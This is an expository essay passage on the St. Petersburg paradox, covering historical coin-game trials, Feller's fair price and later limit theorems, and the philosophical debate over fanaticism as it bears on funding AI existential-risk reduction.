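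Buffon had already tried a long series of games by having a child play 2,048 of them. Hey and colleagues believe this was the first statistical experiment ever reported. *Three Hundred Years of the St. Petersburg Paradox* (Huang, 2013) lists the results alongside the numbers that theory predicts.

| Heads on toss | Prize in écus | Predicted games | Buffon's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,061 |
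| 2 | 2 | 512 | 494 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | 232 |
| 4 | 8 | 128 | 137 |
| 5 | 16 | 64 | 56 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 29 |
| 7 | 64 | 16 | 25 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 256 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 or later | 512 or more | 4 | 0 |

The child won 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 per game, and Buffon concluded that about 5 écus was a fair price. He also argued from theory that in 2,048 (2^11) games, one expects 1,024 to end on the first toss, 512 on the second, and so on down to one on the eleventh. Each of these eleven groups pays 1,024 écus in total, so together they pay an average of 5.5 écus per game. Buffon dropped the one remaining game as unimportant. But if it ended on the twelfth toss, it would pay 2,048 écus and raise the average by one écu, and a later toss would raise it further.

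Buffon's low average was partly luck. Each game has a 1/512 chance of lasting beyond the ninth toss, so the chance that none of 2,048 games does so is about 1.8%. *An Empirical Approach to the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2011) also finds his result unlikely. De Morgan later published the counts from three more series of 2,048 games, played by his correspondents. With the same prizes, their averages were 5.6, 22.3 and 26.0 ducats. In each of the two series with the highest averages, one game ended on toss 16 and paid 32,768 ducats, more than all the other games in the series combined. The chance of that in a single game is 1/65,536, which Buffon would count as zero. Someone who plays thousands of games can therefore lose a lot by ignoring such chances.

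### Feller's price for a series

In 1889 Sydney Lupton extended Buffon's estimate to a series of any length. For N games the price is ½ log₂ N ducats each, where log₂ N is the number of times one must double 1 to reach N. William Feller proved in 1945 that this price is fair in a precise sense. If S is Paul's total winnings, then as N grows,

S / (N × ½ log₂ N) → 1 in probability

The denominator is the total of Paul's fees. As the series gets longer, the chance that his winnings differ from his fees by more than any given margin, such as 1%, falls towards zero. This result is a weak law of large numbers.

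Gut and Martin-Löf (2015) prove this for a family of similar games in *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* by truncation, which means cutting off the largest prizes. For the coin game, let the cut-off be L = N log₂ N ducats.

1. The chance that one game pays more than L is less than 1/L. The chance that any of the N games does so is therefore less than N/L = 1/log₂ N, which shrinks to zero. Counting these prizes as zero will thus rarely change the total.
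2. Each prize up to L adds half a ducat to the expected value of a game, which comes to about ½ log₂ L = ½ (log₂ N + log₂ log₂ N). For very large N, the second term is small compared with the first, so this is close to Feller's price.
3. The variance of a truncated game, a measure of how widely its prizes vary, is less than L. The standard deviation of the total over N games is therefore less than √(N × L) = N√(log₂ N). The fees grow faster than this, so large deviations become improbable relative to the fees.

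The proof shows that the large prizes are unlikely to occur at all in a series of a given length, whereas Buffon's argument treats them as impossible. The cut-off also rises with N, because a longer series makes larger prizes realistic.

Convergence is very slow. For a million games, the bound in the third step is still about 45% of the total fees. The price in the second step, which is the alternative fee Dutka mentioned, is 12.1 ducats for a million games, compared with 10.0 ducats for Feller's.

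### Dutka's simulation and the size of the errors

A simulation of 22,528 games, almost certainly Dutka's, provides a test of Feller's price. Mattalia gives the simulated average as 7.23 and Feller's estimate as 7.34, as he does in his preprint. He seems to have swapped the two figures, because Feller's formula, ½ log₂ 22,528, gives 7.23. Dutka's alternative fee does not explain the 7.34, since it would be 9.16. If the figures were swapped, the simulated games paid about 1.5% more than Feller's price. Mattalia also ran his own simulations.

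| Series | Games | Feller's price | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 2,048 | 5.50 | 4.91 |
| De Morgan's correspondents | 2,048 each | 5.50 | 5.62, 22.26 and 26.00 |
| Mattalia | 10,000 | 6.64 | 9.31 |
| Mattalia | 20,000 | 7.14 | 7.28 |
| Dutka, with the figures exchanged | 22,528 | 7.23 | 7.34 |
| Mattalia | 100,000 | 8.30 | 9.51 |
| Mattalia | 1,000,000 | 9.97 | 11.14 |

Dutka's close agreement was partly luck, as a theorem Anders Martin-Löf published in 1985 shows. Martin-Löf studied the difference between the average winnings and Feller's price for series of 2, 4, 8, 16 games and so on. The probabilities of this difference settle into a fixed pattern and the difference does not shrink to zero, so an error of several ducats per game remains possible however long the series.

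The largest prizes are the reason. When N is a power of two, a series of N games contains on average half a game that pays exactly N ducats, a quarter of a game that pays 2N, an eighth that pays 4N, and so on. One such prize raises the average winnings by 1, 2 or 4 ducats respectively, so the expected increases are 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, the original series again. Any long series has about a 12% chance of including a prize of at least 8N, which adds eight ducats or more to the average. Feller's ratio approaches 1 only because his price eventually becomes much larger than errors of this size.

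Martin-Löf's pattern holds only as N, the number of games, increases through the powers of two. Because every prize is a power of two, the pattern changes as N moves from one power to the next, and Gut and Martin-Löf note that no single limiting distribution covers all series lengths.

Feller's result also has no strong version, which would guarantee that the ratio of winnings to fees settles at 1 in one endless series of games. Csörgő and Simons report that Chow and Robbins showed that this guarantee fails. The chance that the Nth game pays more than any fixed multiple of N log₂ N, such as a hundred times, is roughly proportional to 1/(N log₂ N), and these chances add up to infinity over all N. Since the games are independent, such prizes are certain to keep turning up, although the waits between them are immense. Each one is many times the total fees to date.

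### The price of a single game

Feller wrote that "the modern student will hardly understand the mysterious discussions" of the paradox. His theorem explains long series of games but doesn't help price a single game. For N = 1 his formula gives a price of zero, although Paul always wins at least one ducat. A price of 20 ducats would require about 1.1 trillion games, which would take nearly 35,000 years at one game a second.

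The price per game also depends on how the players group their games. Two separate series of 1,024 games cost 5 ducats a game, while one series of 2,048 costs 5.5, although Paul plays the same number of games for the same prizes. Csörgő and Simons see the lack of any fixed fair fee for a single game as the heart of the paradox, and Feller did not supply such a fee.

In a 1949 note, Steinhaus proposed a set of fees that doesn't require knowing the number of games in advance. The fees for successive games are 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, so half are one ducat, a quarter are two and an eighth are four. In the long run, Paul pays each amount as often as he wins it. But the scheme assumes that he plays every game. Each odd-numbered game costs one ducat and always pays at least that much, so if Paul could choose, he would play only those.

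Paul can find the missing price by applying a threshold to the whole series. In N games, the chance that at least one game has its first head on toss k is at most N/2^k. If Paul ignores every toss for which this bound is below 1/10,000, about log₂(10,000 × N) tosses remain, and the price per game in ducats is half that number. This gives about 6.6 ducats for one game and 12.1 for each of 2,048 games, and the ratio of this price to Feller's approaches 1 as N grows. However, the price of a single game depends entirely on the choice of 1/10,000, and Feller's theorem gives no reason to prefer that threshold to any other.

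## Fanaticism and the case for spending on AI risk

The usual replies to the infinite price rely partly on facts about money. A ducat means less to a rich man than to a poor one, and Peter has a limited supply of them. Neither fact obviously applies to human lives, since the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Totalism, the view that an outcome is as good as the sum of the value in all the lives it contains, therefore sets no upper limit on value. If Peter's prizes were happy lives, the game would again be better than any certain good.

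A single large prize is enough to cause problems for expected value reasoning. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can fund either bednets or speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The bednets would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The research will almost certainly fail, but it could make infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. At those odds, a finite prize of 10^101 lives would also be enough.

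Fanaticism, the general principle behind this verdict, is the claim that for any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Under the expected value rule, fanaticism is true whenever value has no upper limit. The gamble is worth ε × V, which exceeds v when V is greater than v/ε, so longer odds call for a larger V. Menger used the same reasoning to build a series of prizes.

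### Fifty thousand good trades

Giving up the expected value rule does not eliminate fanaticism. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each further trade also multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth.

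| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good, yet after 50,000 of them the person has swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death that night. There are three possible responses. The first is to accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and say that the last ticket is better than the first. The second is to refuse one of the trades, which they call timidity, and hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

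Beckstead and Thomas leave the debate about transitivity to others. Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade without approving of the whole series, but this does not help the person with the ticket, who still has a reason to trade again wherever they stop.

Accepting fanaticism leads back to the St. Petersburg paradox. Fanaticism implies that for any prize, there is a larger one such that a one-half chance of it is better than the first prize for certain. A one-quarter chance of some still larger prize is better than the second prize for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these chances together is better than any prize it can pay out. Suppose that two people each hold a ticket for a separate game like this. Whatever the first person wins, they would prefer to trade it for the second person's unplayed ticket, although the two tickets were equally good to begin with.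 The St. Petersburg game has the same odd result, but this argument reaches it without multiplying values by probabilities.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it is worse. He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, since people handle small probabilities badly. In studies he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one, and some would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuition but don't show that it is mistaken, because a chance of 1 in 100 is vastly larger than a chance of 1 in 10^100.

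His next argument is about scale. Suppose that a guaranteed good v is at least as good as a chance ε of any prize, however large. If some smaller guaranteed good is worse than a chance ε of some prize, then multiplying both values until the smaller good equals v makes the gamble no longer better, although only the scale has changed. If no guaranteed good, however small, is worse than such a gamble, then somewhere between ε and 1 there are two almost equal probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than a trifle at the higher one. A ceiling on utility has the first consequence, and a fixed probability threshold has the second.

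Wilkinson puts most weight on an example about the ancient Indus Valley. A totalist counts all the value in history, including the unknown amount in that civilisation. If this uncertainty is spread widely enough, a chance ε of adding some enormous value V gives a better chance of reaching any given total than adding v for certain. Almost every decision theory accepts that this makes the risky option better. But someone who rejects fanaticism, and who also holds that a known amount of past value should make no difference to the choice, would stop thinking the risky option better once they learned how much value the Indus Valley contained, whatever the amount. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to need years of digging to reach a conclusion that one can already predict.

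*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that fanatics have the same problem. Suppose that Paul can choose between two independent St. Petersburg games whose prizes are numbers of lives, and that the second has slightly better prizes. He should prefer the second. But once he learns the second game's prize, which must be finite, he should prefer the first game, because while unplayed it is better than any finite number of lives. He knows in advance that this will happen whatever the prize turns out to be. Wilkinson's principle, that nobody should hold a preference they know they would drop whatever they learned, therefore rules out fanaticism itself. Someone who maximises expected utility with a ceiling on utility can always obey the principle, but they must either let a known amount of value in the distant past affect their choices or deny that enough extra value far away can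 always make up for a loss nearby. Limiting the principle to questions with finitely many answers would stop it from ruling out fanaticism in this way, but would also exclude Wilkinson's own example, which needs an unlimited range of possible values for the Indus Valley.

Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument against timidity from the idea that events in distant galaxies should not affect which of two local options is better. Russell uses the coin game against this idea too. Game W pays 1, 2, 4, 8 million happy lives and so on. Games X and Y have the same odds as W, but each of their prizes is half a million lives smaller, so W is better than either. An extra coin decides which of X and Y pays its smallest prize. The other pays twice what W pays, minus half a million.

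| Extra coin | First heads on toss | W | X | Y | X + Y | Two copies of W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Tails | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |

If distant events never matter, then W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there, because W is better in each place. But the total number of lives is the same in every case. Anyone who cares only about the number of lives and accepts that W is better than X must therefore also accept that distant events sometimes matter.

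Russell does not say whether fanaticism is true. The principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism in their general form, but restricted versions support it. Wilkinson therefore has not proven that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it, though Russell's criticism does not undermine his argument about scale.

### The older resolutions applied to lives

Dutka's article appeared decades before these papers, and the following comparisons are not his.

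Cramer's first proposal, a ceiling on utility, rules out fanaticism and avoids the paradoxes of the coin game, while Bernoulli's logarithm does not because it has no upper limit. But a ceiling is harder to defend for lives than for money. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that a coin flip decides between 10 billion years of happy life, which is already very close to the limit, and an hour of misery. Raising the happy prize to 10^80 years would then not justify adding one second to the misery. A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes helping people today less important if enough people flourished long ago in other galaxies.

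The exact ceiling hardly affected Cramer's price, but it matters a great deal for spending on AI risk. For a single gamble with a fixed probability and a large enough prize, doubling the ceiling doubles the gamble's value.

Probability discounting has modern defenders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that no rule for practical decisions can demand infinite precision, so each gamble must have some threshold, which may vary between gambles, below which probabilities can be ignored. Wilkinson points out that Smith prefers to set the threshold below the smallest probability in any gamble with finitely many outcomes, so it does not rule out fanaticism. Smith's rule also permits people to ignore small chances but does not require them to, so a donor who chose the positronium research would not break it.

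A fixed threshold does exclude fanaticism, but it has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas use the version that avoids the fourteen-toss objection to Buffon. Even so, someone following the rule would never prefer a chance of creating 10^80 lives to a chance of creating one life if the first chance were just below the threshold and the second just above it. In 2016, Yoaav Isaacs found a different problem with Smith's principle. Combined with a consistency condition that Smith also accepts, it sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

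A physical limit on how many people can ever live would play the same role for lives as Peter's finite bank does in the coin game. If everyone knew that the limit was 10^24, saving one life for certain would be better than any gamble with odds longer than 1 in 10^24. But nobody can check this limit the way an auditor could check a bank's funds. If there is even a one in a million chance that the true limit is 10^40, that chance adds as many as 10^34 lives to the expected prize, ten billion times the original limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson with the corresponding point about the coin game, that any chance at all that the bank can pay every prize makes the expected value infinite again.

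Doubt about whether utility has a ceiling has a similar effect. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who weighs rival moral theories by expected utility, and gives any credence to a theory with unbounded value, will have fanatical preferences too. They regard this as a possible objection to weighing theories that way.

Repeated play offers the least help. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people live only once and cannot expect a long run of gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so fanatical choices will eventually produce good results if people make enough of them. This works for separate gambles, such as research projects on unrelated diseases, but not for preventing human extinction, because all the donors are betting on the same event. Their gifts can raise the chance of success, but there will be only one outcome, so the results cannot average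 out.

### Three probabilities in the case for AI safety

Russell says these puzzles matter in practice because money that could prevent thousands of cases of malaria could instead slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe from climate change, AI or a pandemic. The case for the second use often rests on the size of the future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the best options today are mostly those with the best effects on the far future. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they start with a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years with ten billion people in each century, which gives 10^14 expected future lives. When they allow for space settlements or digital minds, they think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They consider fanaticism one of the most serious objections to their view, and they reply in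 part by citing Wilkinson's case for accepting it.

Whether the objection applies to AI depends on which probability we consider. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction this century, that a billion-dollar research programme would reduce this risk by a hundredth, and that a $2,000 gift has a proportional share of the effect.

| Event | Probability | By Buffon's threshold (1/10,000) | By Borel's threshold (1/1,000,000) |
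|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts |
| The programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts |
| One gift prevents it | 1 in 50 billion | ignored | ignored |

People who deny that AI risk is a Pascalian concern often cite the chance of a catastrophe, while people who think it is one cite how much spending would change that chance. Both can be right about their figures. The chance of a catastrophe shows whether the problem is worth worrying about, but a donor or a government is paying for a change in that chance.

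The programme needs 500,000 gifts of $2,000. If the threshold applies to each gift separately and every donor ignores a chance of 1 in 50 billion, nobody gives, even though the programme as a whole is worth considering by Borel's standard. Applying the threshold to the whole programme avoids this, but then someone has to decide which gifts belong together, much as Feller's price depended on how the players grouped their games. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that views which undermine mainstream longtermist projects tend also to undermine voting and fastening a seatbelt. According to a forum *Summary* of her working paper, Petra Kosonen likewise argues that ignoring small probabilities does not defeat longtermism.

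The probability of success is also tiny whether or not we count future people. If only the eight billion people now alive are at stake, the prize is smaller, but the gift's chance of success is still 1 in 50 billion.

| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved per $2,000, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | If the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 10^14 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10^24 | 20 trillion | 200 trillion |

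In Wilkinson's example, the same sum spent on bednets saves one life. If only living people count, AI safety is the worse choice at the lower risk and the better one at the higher risk, so the decision depends on ordinary estimates of danger and cost. On the same basis, a commenter on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* argues that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends most highly. With eight billion people alive, that is about $2,900 a life. The risk would have to be at least one percent to begin with, and someone would have to know how to reduce it.

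The second condition is the weaker part of the argument. Another commenter in that discussion doubts that efforts other than building up the field have done more good than harm. If a programme had a 51% chance of lowering the risk and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit would shrink fiftyfold. At the higher risk, a gift would then save 0.03 of a living person in expectation, well below the figure for bednets, though it would still save 400 lives if 10^14 were at stake.

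When people are unsure whether AI safety spending helps, the case for it therefore depends mostly on the number of future lives, and here the charge of fanaticism has some force. With 10^24 lives at stake, a sceptic could cut the estimated effect by a factor of a trillion and the gift would still beat the bednets by at least twenty to one. If an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion, evidence about AI hardly affects it. Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument for reducing existential risk is more extreme. As Russell describes it, cutting the risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Kokotajlo calls it naive to insist on putting extinction first even at odds of one in a quadrillion. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* goes further and defends a decision theory that rejects fanaticism altogether.

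Rejecting fanaticism means holding that some odds are too long for any prize, which does not settle the question of AI spending. Someone can accept odds of 1 in 50 billion and still refuse 1 in 10^24. Fanaticism is also an unsafe basis for such spending, because a fanatic would prefer any other project with a large enough prize, however unlikely it is to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics will be driven to prefer any chance of an infinite good to every finite one. They suggest that protecting civilisation might still be the best policy, since a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to find an infinite good if there is one. A fanatic would then fund AI safety mainly to keep that search going, and would treat the billions of deaths in a catastrophe as a minor consideration.
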